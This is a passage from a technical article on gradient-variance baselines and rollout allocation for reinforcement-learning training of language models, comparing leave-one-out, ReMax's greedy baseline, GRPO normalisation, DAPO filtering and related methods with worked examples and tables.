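Suppose 16 responses are split between two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9. The rule assigns about 10 to the first and 6 to the second, which lowers the summed variance by 6% compared with 8 each. If the second success rate is 0.98, the split is about 12 and 4, and the reduction is 24%. The method therefore helps mainly when some prompts have success rates near 0 or 1.

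Nguyen and colleagues replace each score vector with its length to make the variance easier to analyse. This gives the right dependence on p and K but the wrong constant. Their formula contains the variance of these lengths, so it would be zero if all score vectors were equally long, even though vectors pointing in different directions still produce noise. The error doesn't affect the allocation as long as the constant is the same for every prompt, which they assume.

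For the group-mean baseline, their formula is (K − 1)/K² instead of 1/(K − 1). The two differ by a factor of (1 − 1/K)² because the group mean scales the gradient by 1 − 1/K. A group of one therefore has zero variance, but it also contributes no gradient. They rule out K = 1 as a solution by requiring at least three responses per prompt. Varying K across prompts with the group-mean baseline also reintroduces the bias from unequal group sizes, which leave-one-out avoids.

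VIP must set the group sizes before p is known, so it predicts p from the model's recent results on similar prompts. It measures similarity using text embeddings. The method adds about 1% to the training time.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and an average of eight responses per prompt, VIP raised the average accuracy of leave-one-out on AIME 2024 from 3.4% to 9.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 18% to 20%. On AIME 2025, the larger model's average stayed at 11%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%.

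These gains are hard to separate from chance. Without VIP, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.9% with the group mean and 3.4% with leave-one-out. With eight responses for every prompt, the two methods differ only in the size of the update, so the 4.5-point gap probably comes from random variation between runs or some other difference in the set-up. That gap is nearly as large as the improvement from VIP.

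Another sensible aim, besides minimising variance, is to find a first correct answer to a problem that the model has never solved. Such an answer could be especially valuable, but VIP gives these problems few responses because it predicts little noise there. HORA, the method in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), allocates responses by the chance of finding a first correct answer. It draws eight responses per prompt, then assigns the rest one at a time, each to the prompt where one more response is most likely to provide the first success among the additional responses.

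HORA estimates these chances by assuming that, before the first eight responses, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For example, if two prompts have 64 responses between them, and the model got 0 of the first 8 right on one and 4 of 8 on the other, HORA gives 47 responses to the unsolved prompt and 17 to the other. With the same estimated success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the variance rule would give them about 24 and 40.

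Wang and colleagues compared HORA with equal groups of 32, using the same total number of responses. The two methods gave similar single-attempt accuracy for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, HORA's accuracy was 3.1 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.1 points higher on AMC 2023. HORA's largest gains came when the model had many attempts at each problem. With 1,024 attempts, the gain on AIME 2025 was 13.3 points, or four more of the exam's 30 problems solved at least once.

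HORA is not exactly unbiased, because the first eight rewards determine the group size and are then reused in the update. A response's own reward can therefore influence its weight, which breaks the independence that the leave-one-out proof requires. VIP avoids this by fixing the group sizes before drawing any responses.

In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's allocation method averaged 47.8% over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for DAPO and 45.9% for GRPO. All three methods trained on 16,384 responses per update, but GRPO generated 16,384 responses to get them, the new method 24,576 and DAPO 49,152. The new method thus gained 1.9 points over GRPO by generating 50% more responses. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its gain over GRPO was only 0.4 points.

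## The greedy-decoding baseline of ReMax

With only a few responses per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline is noisy because it averages a few random draws. ReMax avoids this randomness by using the reward of one response that the model builds without sampling. Li and colleagues designed the method for training chat models on scores from a reward model. For each prompt, the trainer:

1. samples one response from the current policy
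2. builds a second, greedy response by choosing the most probable token at every step
3. subtracts the greedy response's reward from the sampled response's reward to get the advantage
4. multiplies the advantage by the sampled response's score and averages over the prompts in the batch.

The trainer uses the greedy response only for comparison, so it computes no gradient for that response. It can also sample K responses and compare them all with the same greedy response.

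When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage is zero unless the sampled and greedy responses earn different rewards. If the greedy response is correct, a sampled success gets an advantage of 0 and a sampled failure gets −1, so the model learns only from failures. If the greedy response is wrong, a sampled success gets 1 and a sampled failure gets 0, as they would without a baseline.

### Why the greedy baseline causes no bias

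The prompt and the parameters determine the greedy response. Its reward b is therefore the same whichever response the sampler draws, and

E[b s] = b E[s] = 0.

The expected gradient is still g. The baseline depends on the parameters and may change after the update, but the zero-mean identity holds at each parameter setting. The trainer also treats b as a constant when differentiating.

If the reward is itself random, for instance because the model uses a tool with unpredictable results, the baseline b varies from one attempt to the next. b is still independent of the sampled response, so this randomness adds variance but no bias.

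The proof requires the sampled response to come from the policy π. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which at each step allows only the most probable tokens that together make up about 90% of the probability. If the trainer computes scores from the full distribution, the scores no longer average exactly to zero over these samples. The choice of baseline then affects the expected gradient, including for leave-one-out. Clipping the importance ratio can have a similar effect.

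Li and colleagues also prove that ReMax converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the number of updates. The proof doesn't show that the greedy baseline reduces noise, because it uses only the fact that an advantage is at most twice the largest reward in absolute value. The resulting bound on the variance is four times as large as the one the same argument would give with no baseline.

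### Earlier greedy baselines

Rennie and colleagues used the same baseline in 2017 to train image-captioning models, and called the method self-critical sequence training. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that the method produced better captions and lower gradient variance than a learned baseline, and that researchers later used it for summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition.

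Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, used a greedy baseline for the travelling salesman problem and other routing tasks. They reasoned that an algorithm will usually do worse on a harder problem, so the length of its greedy route is a good guide to the length to expect.

*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* takes its baseline from a frozen copy of the model. At the end of each pass through the training data, the training procedure compares the current model with the frozen copy on 10,000 fresh problems, using greedy decoding for both. It replaces the frozen copy with the current model only if the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because the frozen copy is fixed before the sampler draws a route.

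Freezing the copy also reduces the computation the baseline needs. An extra route per problem should increase computation by about 50%, but Kool and colleagues measured an increase of 25%, because the trainer can compute a whole epoch's baselines in advance, in large batches and without storing anything for gradients. ReMax uses the current model instead, so it needs no second copy in memory and its baseline is never out of date.

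### One response as an estimate of the mean

If the length of the score vector is unrelated to reward, the variance is proportional to σ² + (μ − b)². The greedy baseline has no sampling noise, but it can be far from μ, and sampling more responses doesn't reduce that distance.

The greedy reward is not in general the mode of the reward distribution, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. The greedy response isn't necessarily the most probable response either. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and then picks among ten continuations of almost equal probability, and begins with "B" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding picks an "A" response with a probability of only about 6%, although the "B" response has a probability of 40%.

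With rewards of 0 or 1, the greedy baseline is also 0 or 1, while the mean reward p is usually in between. The variance is proportional to 1 − p if the greedy response is correct and to p if it is wrong. With the true mean as the baseline, it is proportional to p(1 − p). The table shows how many times larger the variance is with the greedy baseline than with the true mean.

| Success rate p | Greedy response correct (1/p) | Greedy response wrong (1/(1 − p)) |
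|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10.0 |

The greedy baseline works well on easy prompts when the greedy response is correct. On hard prompts, the greedy response is usually wrong, which makes the baseline 0, so the extra response doesn't reduce the variance. But even the true mean would reduce it by only a fraction p, which is small on these prompts. The greedy baseline increases the variance most when the greedy response is correct on a prompt that the model rarely solves. At p = 0.1, the variance is then nine times as large as it would be without a baseline.

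At p = 0.5, the greedy baseline always doubles the variance relative to the true mean. A single randomly drawn response would also double it, since its reward has variance σ² around μ. In general, the greedy response is a better baseline than one random response if (μ − b)² is less than σ². For rewards of 0 or 1, this is true only if the greedy response gets the more common reward for that prompt.

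A few greedy responses with rewards far from the mean can account for much of the noise in a batch. Suppose a sampled response is correct with probability p = 0.9 on every prompt in a batch, and the greedy response is correct on 95% of the prompts. The average variance is then 56% higher than with the true mean as the baseline, compared with 11% higher if the greedy response were always correct.

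Suppose a policy has 90 correct responses with probability 1% each and one wrong response with probability 10%. The policy is right 90% of the time, but its most probable response is the wrong one, so the greedy baseline is 0. With one softmax parameter per response, the exact variance of the gradient estimate is 0.891 with the greedy baseline, about 13 times the 0.067 obtained with the true mean as the baseline.

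### The exact variance with two responses

Li and colleagues analyse the variance for a softmax policy with two responses. Let r₁ be the reward of the better response, which has probability p, and r₂ the reward of the worse one. The best baseline is then b* = (1 − p)r₁ + p r₂, and using a baseline b instead of none changes the variance by

2p(1 − p) b (b − 2b*).

The variance falls if b lies strictly between 0 and 2b*. When p is below 0.5, the greedy response is the worse one, so b = r₂ and the change is

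2p(1 − p) r₂ [r₂ − 2(1 − p)r₁ − 2p r₂].

If both rewards are positive, the bracket is negative because r₂ is smaller than r₁. Li and colleagues prove that ReMax then always has lower variance than plain REINFORCE.

They assume positive rewards "without loss of generality", but the result depends on this assumption. With r₂ = 0, the change is zero. It can also be positive when rewards are negative. Take r₁ = 0, r₂ = −1 and p = 0.1. The variance is 0.0018 without a baseline and 0.1458 with the greedy one, 81 times as much. (An earlier preprint of the paper omitted the factor r₂ in front of the bracket and did not require positive rewards.)

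This counterexample is the usual two-response example with 1 subtracted from both rewards. The shift leaves the variance of ReMax at 0.1458 because it changes the sampled and greedy rewards equally. But it lowers the variance of REINFORCE without a baseline from 0.1458 to 0.0018, because the rare correct response, which has the longer score vector, now has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing to the estimate. Whether ReMax improves on plain REINFORCE therefore depends partly on where zero falls on the reward scale. Reward models often give negative rewards, and in one batch from the Llama-2-7B experiments the rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25.

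When p is above 0.5, the greedy response is the better one and b = r₁. The variance then falls only if

p < 1/2 + r₂/(2(r₁ − r₂)).

The appendix of the paper gives this condition, and the formula above confirms it. The main text has r₁ in place of r₂ in the numerator of the fraction, which would wrongly imply that ReMax reduces the variance for every p when the rewards are 0 and 1. If r₂ is at least half of r₁, the correct condition does hold for every p below 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, it never holds above 0.5. The variances are then:

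| Success rate p | No baseline | True mean | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1458 | 0.1152 | 0.1458 |
| 0.3 | 0.2058 | 0.0672 | 0.2058 |
| 0.7 | 0.0378 | 0.0672 | 0.2058 |
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.1152 | 0.1458 |

For p above 0.5, the variance in the greedy column is 2p³(1 − p). At p = 0.9, this is 81 times the variance with no baseline, whereas under the simplified rule it should be one ninth of the variance with no baseline.

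The two disagree because the simplified rule ignores the difference in score length. Without a baseline, only the correct response contributes to the estimate. With b = 1, only the wrong response contributes, and its score is nine times as long as the correct response's.

The disagreement nearly disappears for the earlier 20-response policy, whose scores are all of similar length. The greedy response is correct there, and using it as the baseline lowers the variance from 0.810 to 0.105, an 87% reduction that is close to the 89% the simplified rule predicts.

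Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReMax can increase the variance when the better response dominates. They note that the expected reward has the same weakness, as Dayan had already found. In their two-response setting, the expected reward reduces the variance only when p is below 2/3 + r₂/(3(r₁ − r₂)). They also suggest that the extra noise may be useful, because it slows training on prompts the model already handles well and so may keep it from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. That seems a poor reason to accept the noise. All prompts share the same parameters, so noise from a mastered prompt also disturbs what the model learns from the others. A KL penalty or a lower learning rate can restrain the model without adding noise.

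### When the policy settles on one response

A policy that gives most of its probability to one response will often sample the greedy response. The advantage is then zero, so the sample contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

This can also protect the model from settling on a mediocre response. In Chung and colleagues' three-response problem, the policy could get stuck on the response worth 0.7 when b* was the baseline. With the greedy baseline, b becomes 0.7 as soon as that response is the most probable. Drawing it again then doesn't change the policy, so repeated draws can't lock it in, while drawing the best response makes that response more probable. With the true mean as baseline, each draw of the mediocre response still makes it slightly more probable.

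It's possible to avoid training on the wasted draws. Kool and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on sampling without replacement, discuss "sum-and-sample" estimators, which count some outcomes exactly and sample only from the rest. To apply this to ReMax, call the greedy response y_g. Its advantage relative to itself is zero, so its exact contribution vanishes and the true gradient is

g = (1 − π(y_g)) E[(R − b) s | y ≠ y_g].

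The trainer can draw responses until one differs from the greedy response, then multiply that response's contribution by 1 − π(y_g) to correct the bias that redrawing would otherwise cause. In the two-response example at p = 0.9, the differing response is always the wrong one, so the estimate is 0.1 × (−1) × (−0.9)(1, −1) = 0.09(1, −1), which is the true gradient.

In this example, it takes ten draws on average to get a wrong response, so the method mainly saves training passes. The benefit is greatest for short answers. A long response rarely matches the greedy one word for word, so the weight is almost 1 and the estimate is nearly the same as ordinary ReMax's.

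### Comparison with leave-one-out at equal cost

A trainer that generates a greedy response could instead sample one more response and use leave-one-out. With K samples and one greedy response, the simplified rule gives a variance proportional to

[σ² + (μ − b)²]/K.

With K + 1 samples and the leave-one-out baseline, it is proportional to

σ²/K.

Leave-one-out therefore has lower variance for the same number of generated responses, unless the greedy reward equals the mean, when the two variances are equal. The extra sample improves the baseline and also contributes to the gradient, while the greedy response serves only as a baseline. For rewards of 0 or 1, the ratio between the two variances is 1/p or 1/(1 − p) for any K, as in the earlier table.

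The exact calculation for the 20-response policy gives a similar result. At p = 0.9, the estimate from one sample and a greedy response has a variance of 0.105, compared with 0.088 for leave-one-out with two samples.

ReMax does have the advantage of training on one response fewer. Let c be the time needed to generate a response divided by the time needed to train on it, and let δ = (μ − b)²/σ² be the greedy baseline's extra variance relative to σ². If the trainer uses any time it saves to process more prompts, and if the choice of prompts adds little noise, ReMax with K samples has lower variance than leave-one-out with K + 1 when

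δ < 1/((K + 1)c + K).

Li and colleagues' timings for Llama-2-7B give two realistic values of c. They trained on samples of 512 tokens using four graphics processors. When the processors' memory held all the training data, generating two responses per prompt took 9.2 seconds per step and training on one took 4.0 seconds, so c was 4.6/4.0 = 1.15. When they moved part of the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory, which saves space but slows training, the times were 10.4 and 14.0 seconds, so c was 5.2/14.0 = 0.37. The table also includes a case where generation takes four times as long as training. The last column gives the success rate above which ReMax has lower variance with K = 1, assuming rewards of 0 or 1 and a correct greedy response.

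| Generation time relative to training, c | Largest δ at which ReMax is better | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Larger groups favour leave-one-out even more. With c = 1.15 and K = 7, the success rate has to be above 0.94 for ReMax to be better. When the greedy response is wrong, ReMax can also be better at low success rates, but plain REINFORCE would produce the same update without generating the greedy response.

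Li and colleagues instead compared ReMax with PPO. By their count, PPO generates one response and trains two models, the policy and the critic, while ReMax generates two responses and trains one model. This saved time because they found that generating a response was usually faster than training a model. ReMax also used about 46% less memory, so it didn't need to move optimizer data out of the processors' memory, as PPO did. An epoch took 1.8 hours with ReMax and 2.9 hours with PPO.

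The exchange is less attractive for models that write long chains of reasoning. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel during training, so longer responses tend to increase c. Even with 512 tokens and enough memory, generating a response took slightly longer than training on it.

Stopping the greedy response early reduces computation. Li and colleagues noticed that their reward model often scored the beginning of a response similarly to the whole. For one description of Microsoft, the scores were 0.18 for a shortened version and 0.55 for the full text. When they limited the greedy response to 128 tokens instead of 256, the time per epoch fell from 1.8 to 1.4 hours and the trained model performed about as well. With a limit of 64 tokens, performance dropped substantially.

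Stopping the greedy response early causes no bias, because the prompt and parameters still determine the shortened response. But it would not work for maths problems where the reward depends on a final answer. The shortened response would usually contain no answer and get a reward of 0, so the baseline would have no effect.

### Measurements

Li and colleagues compared ReMax with plain REINFORCE by training OPT-1.3B on human-preference dialogues. Without a baseline, the gradient norm rose rapidly and training diverged. With the greedy baseline, the norm stayed much lower and the reward improved. On the larger Llama-2-7B, plain REINFORCE did not diverge, but it fluctuated more and earned less reward than ReMax.

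ReMax reports the norm of the gradient because storing enough gradients to compute the variance would take too much memory. The norm is an imperfect substitute, since it also depends on the true gradient, and the two models differed soon after training began. Still, the gap on OPT-1.3B was large enough that the variances probably differed greatly too. But the rewards were so far from zero that almost any estimate of a prompt's usual reward would have been much better than no baseline. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a baseline, but not for preferring the greedy one to an average over samples.

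ReMax also did well against PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama-2-7B model trained with ReMax won 81.4% of comparisons with the model it started from, and the one trained with PPO won 78.3%, on 805 prompts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap is weak evidence that ReMax is better. The results do suggest that a model of this kind can be trained without a critic.

Luo compared the greedy baseline with leave-one-out in image captioning. Both methods sampled five captions per image, and the greedy method generated a sixth for its baseline. The reward was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the captions people wrote for the same image. Luo measured how much each parameter's gradient varied between batches and averaged the result over all parameters. Leave-one-out had lower variance throughout training, although it generated one fewer caption per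 image.

We can use this result to estimate how far the greedy caption's reward was from the mean. Under the simplified rule, the variance of leave-one-out with five samples is proportional to σ²/4, and the greedy baseline's is proportional to [σ² + (μ − b)²]/5. Leave-one-out is better only if (μ − b)² is above σ²/4, so the greedy reward must typically have been more than half a standard deviation from the mean. This estimate is rough, because Luo measured each method's variance on the models that method had trained.

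Luo also replaced the greedy caption with a single random one. The CIDEr score fell from 122.7 to 122.1, which would be consistent with a greedy reward less than one standard deviation from the mean. This is weaker evidence, because it rests on a small difference in final performance and some other measures of caption quality improved slightly.

Leave-one-out also gave better captions with all four model designs that Luo tested. The table shows the CIDEr scores.

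| Captioning model | Greedy baseline | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

Luo then trained UpDown for longer, with larger batches, from five starting models. Leave-one-out did a little better in all five cases, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. It was also slightly faster because it needed no greedy caption.

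CIDEr can take many values, so a greedy caption's reward can land close to the mean. When the reward is only 0 or 1, this can happen only if the mean is itself near 0 or 1. With five samples per prompt, the greedy baseline would match or beat leave-one-out only if p is at least 0.8 and the greedy response is correct, or if p is at most 0.2 and it is wrong.

In routing problems, the evidence also moved towards averaging over samples. In 2018, Kool and colleagues found that the frozen greedy baseline was more efficient than a learned value function. In 2019, they reduced the number of maps needed by drawing several routes for each. Those experiments included the greedy baseline, but with only one sampled route per map. Some of the saving therefore came from learning more from each map, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

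## Training steps that make these baselines biased

The proofs that the leave-one-out and greedy baselines are unbiased assume that the responses come from the model being trained, that the update uses every group, and that the advantages are not rescaled. Many trainers break at least one of these assumptions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and most trainers clip importance ratios when another version of the model generated the responses.

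### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and m of the K responses are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is then √(m(K − m))/K. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows, dividing the group-mean advantages by it gives the update

ĝ = (√(m(K − m))/K) (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the mean scores of the correct and wrong responses. This applies to mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. Other groups contribute nothing.

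The average score of a correct response is g/p, because E[R s] = g. Since all scores together average to zero, the average score of a wrong response is −g/(1 − p). The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ therefore averages g/(p(1 − p)) for every mixed group, whatever the value of m, and the expected update is

E[ĝ] = g × E[√(m(K − m))] / (K p(1 − p)).

The table shows how many times longer than the true gradient this is. The values for p = 0.1 also apply to p = 0.9.

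| K | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.1 relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 1.47 |
| Very large | 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

With two responses per prompt, GRPO and leave-one-out always give the same update, because both assign advantages of 1 and −1 when one response is correct and the other is wrong. With three, GRPO's advantages are √2 times the leave-one-out advantages at every success rate, so dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of the step. With four or more, the division also gives more weight to prompts with success rates near 0 or 1.

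As K grows, the factor approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), but slowly for hard prompts. It never exceeds √(K − 1), so with 16 responses even a prompt that the model almost never solves gets only about twice the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5.

### The objective behind the division

With rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the probability p of a correct response, and the true gradient is ∇p. Multiplying ∇p by a function of p gives the gradient of a different objective h(p), whose derivative is that function. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that the expected update has this form whenever an advantage depends only on the response's own reward and the number of other successes in the group. For GRPO with large groups, h(p) is 2 arcsin √p. For fine-tuning only on the correct responses, it is approximately log p.

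These objectives weight the same improvement differently. Raising one success rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 55% if the objective is p, almost twice as much under the GRPO objective, and about seven times as much under log p.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A sufficiently flexible model would maximise all of them by always answering correctly. The choice matters when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others, and they expect the best function to depend on the task.

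They also show how to choose advantages for a different objective h(p). If s of the other K − 1 responses are correct, the advantage of a success should exceed that of a failure by h′(s/(K − 1)). With leave-one-out, this difference is always 1, so the objective is h(p) = p.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates this extra weight from the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 maths problems from the Big-Math dataset. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the gradient from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with eight responses per prompt, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

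In that simulation, each of the 6,000 prompts had its own one-parameter policy. After 150 updates, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also leaves out interference between prompts, since they share no parameters.

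The reweighting may help the model solve more hard problems, which have small gradients, but it gives equal extra weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered. To favour only hard prompts, it would be better to choose an objective that does so directly.

### When the reward depends on chance

The division can do more harm when the reward depends on a random outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO, leave-one-out and GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated models.

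Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the reward is minus the squared error of the stated probability. If one response gives 0.8 and the other gives 0.9, 0.8 is the better answer because it is closer to 0.7.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 0.8 | Reward for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.64 | −0.81 |

With leave-one-out, the answer 0.9 has an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.17 = −0.03, so training discourages it. After division by the standard deviation, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. The answer 0.9 then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which pushes the model towards certainty. The division removes the difference in size between the large loss when a confident prediction is wrong and the small gain when it is right.

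Dividing by each group's standard deviation also cancels any weight that a trainer deliberately gives to a whole group. Lin and colleagues give more weight to a photo when the model correctly answers the same question about edited versions of that photo. They use one scale for the whole batch to preserve this weight.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

With rewards of 0 or 1, all K responses in a group earn the same reward with probability

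p^K + (1 − p)^K.

For eight responses, that is 43% at p = 0.1 and less than 1% at p = 0.5. On Big-Math, it averages 59% over all problems with four responses, 44% with eight and still 17% with 64.

These groups contribute nothing to the leave-one-out update, but the estimate is unbiased only if they count in the average. The other groups must account for the whole gradient, so the expected estimate from a mixed group is

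g / (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K).

Leaving out groups with equal rewards makes the average gradient estimate too large. In the two-response example with p = 0.5 and K = 4, the average over all groups is 0.25(1, −1), and one group in eight has equal rewards. Without those groups, the average is (0.25/0.875)(1, −1) ≈ 0.286(1, −1), which is 8/7 times the true gradient. With K = 8, the factor is 1.01 at p = 0.5, 1.76 at p = 0.1 and 12.9 at p = 0.01.

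Whether this changes the direction of the whole update depends on how the trainer refills the batch. If it redraws the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, every prompt keeps its own factor. For success rates far below 1/K, the factor is about 1/(Kp), so the objective behaves like log p. This strongly favours hard prompts, but redrawing takes a lot of sampling. At p = 0.01, a trainer needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, to get one mixed group.

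If the trainer fills the gaps with new prompts instead, the factors cancel. A prompt with p = 0.1 produces a mixed group only 57% of the time, which offsets its factor of 1.76 (0.57 × 1.76 ≈ 1). Every prompt's expected contribution is then its true gradient times a factor that all prompts share, so the leave-one-out update still points in the right direction on average. Adam largely cancels the change in the update's length. The filter works like a larger batch, because it draws more groups and leaves out those with no effect. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the reweighting from that step remains.

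In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a modest benefit from filtering out equal-reward groups. They trained two maths models with GRPO and eight responses per prompt, with and without this filtering. They also tested their own method, which predicts, before generating any responses, which prompts will give groups with mixed rewards. The table shows the average score (%) over six maths benchmarks.

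| Model | Method | Responses generated | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 573,000 | 6.8 | 37.0 |
| 1.5B | GRPO with filtering | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| 1.5B | LEEPS | 573,000 | 6.8 | 39.2 |
| 7B | GRPO | 369,000 | 12.1 | 45.2 |
| 7B | GRPO with filtering | 768,000 | 16.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | LEEPS | 369,000 | 12.1 | 47.5 |

Filtering more than doubled the number of responses and raised the score by 1.0 and 0.4 points. LEEPS raised it more without extra responses. It chooses prompts before sampling responses, so each group's estimate stays unbiased, but the batch has a larger share of medium-difficulty prompts than the training set. Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts, so a shift in either direction may help in practice.

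### Bias within mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group-based methods learn too little from hard prompts. Their theorems apply only to mixed groups, and they state that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of p when all groups are included. This may explain why their claim seems to contradict the factor of 1.76.

In mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses, the group mean is on average too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. With a success probability of 0.1 and eight responses per group, it averages 0.176 because groups with no correct response are excluded. A correct response then has an average advantage of 0.79, compared with 0.9 if the true mean were used. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little weight.

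Most of that gap arises because the response's own reward is part of the group mean, which reduces the average advantage of a correct response to 0.9 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.79. With leave-one-out, it averages 0.9. Requiring a mixed group hardly affects this advantage at p = 0.1, because a group that contains a success is almost certain to contain a failure too.

Conditioning on mixed groups raises the share of correct responses from 10% to 17.6%. Failures also get a larger penalty, with an average leave-one-out advantage of −0.19 instead of −0.10. Together, these changes make the expected update for this hard prompt 1.76 times the true gradient with leave-one-out and 1.54 times with the group mean, even though correct responses in mixed groups have smaller advantages. Zhou and colleagues cite the paper as a study of GRPO's biases, but their own analysis counts all groups, which makes the leave-one-out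 gradient unbiased.

To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues propose HA-DW. It compares the group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall success rate and multiplies each advantage by

λ exp(±distance),

where λ is a constant and the distance is the gap between the two rates. The sign is positive for successes on harder-than-usual prompts and failures on easier-than-usual ones, and negative for other responses.

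Davis and Recht's result also applies to HA-DW, because the weight depends only on earlier batches and the number of successes in the group. Before any clipping, HA-DW changes the objective to another function of p. If the running estimate is 0.5 and λ is 1, a group with one success in eight at p = 0.1 contributes 38% more on average than it would without HA-DW. The increase is the same for a group with seven successes at p = 0.9. In this case, HA-DW gives more weight to both ends of the difficulty range, as GRPO's division does.

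Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, and tested each on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average score over five maths benchmarks rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B, HA-DW raised the average from 46.5% to 48.7%, or to 47.8% when they used a fixed 0.5 instead of the running estimate. On MATH-500, the gain came mainly from the hardest problems. These results suggest that the extra weight helps, but they aren't evidence that it helps by removing bias.

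### Capped ratios for whole responses

To save time, trainers usually generate responses with separate software, often at lower numerical precision or with weights that are several updates old. Write π_gen for the model that generated a response and π for the model being trained. The importance ratio w = π(y | x)/π_gen(y | x) corrects for the difference, because

E[w s] = Σ π_gen (π/π_gen) s = Σ π s = 0.

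With w s in place of s, the earlier proofs still hold, so any independent baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so it can become extreme. If every token ratio is 1.001, the product over 4,000 tokens is about 55. Trainers therefore often cap the response ratio, as one preset in the training library verl does. With a cap, the weighted score no longer averages to zero.

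Suppose the model in the two-response example generated its responses when p was 0.1, p has since risen to 0.3, and the trainer caps ratios at 2.

| Response | Probability when generated | Ratio | Capped ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.7(1, −1) |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.3(1, −1) |

The true gradient is 0.21(1, −1). With the cap, the weighted score averages −0.07(1, −1), so a constant baseline b gives an expected update of

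(0.14 + 0.07b)(1, −1).

The baseline's value now affects the expected update as well as its variance. The greedy response is wrong, so the greedy baseline is 0 and the update is 0.14(1, −1), a third smaller than it should be. If the rewards were 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, the update without a baseline would be −0.21(1, −1), which makes the correct response less probable. The greedy baseline would then be 5, and the update using it would still make the correct response more probable.

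Leave-one-out gives 0.147(1, −1) for either pair of rewards. On average, it subtracts exactly the part of the update that depends on the general level of the rewards, leaving the covariance between the reward and the weighted score. Han and Hu propose estimating this covariance when ratios are capped. It equals the true gradient if the cap never applies, and adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change it. Subtracting the average score from every score would not change the leave-one-out estimate, with or without a cap.

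The covariance is still 30% shorter than the true gradient here, but the cap can be worth this bias. For a single response with no baseline and rewards of 1 and 0, the cap lowers the variance from 0.79 to 0.35 and adds a squared bias of only 0.01.

In off-policy training, where the responses come from another version of the model, a trainer can also choose the baseline for its effect on what the model learns. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues study a version of REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Lowering the baseline shifts emphasis from discouraging bad responses to reinforcing good ones.

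### Clipped ratios for single tokens

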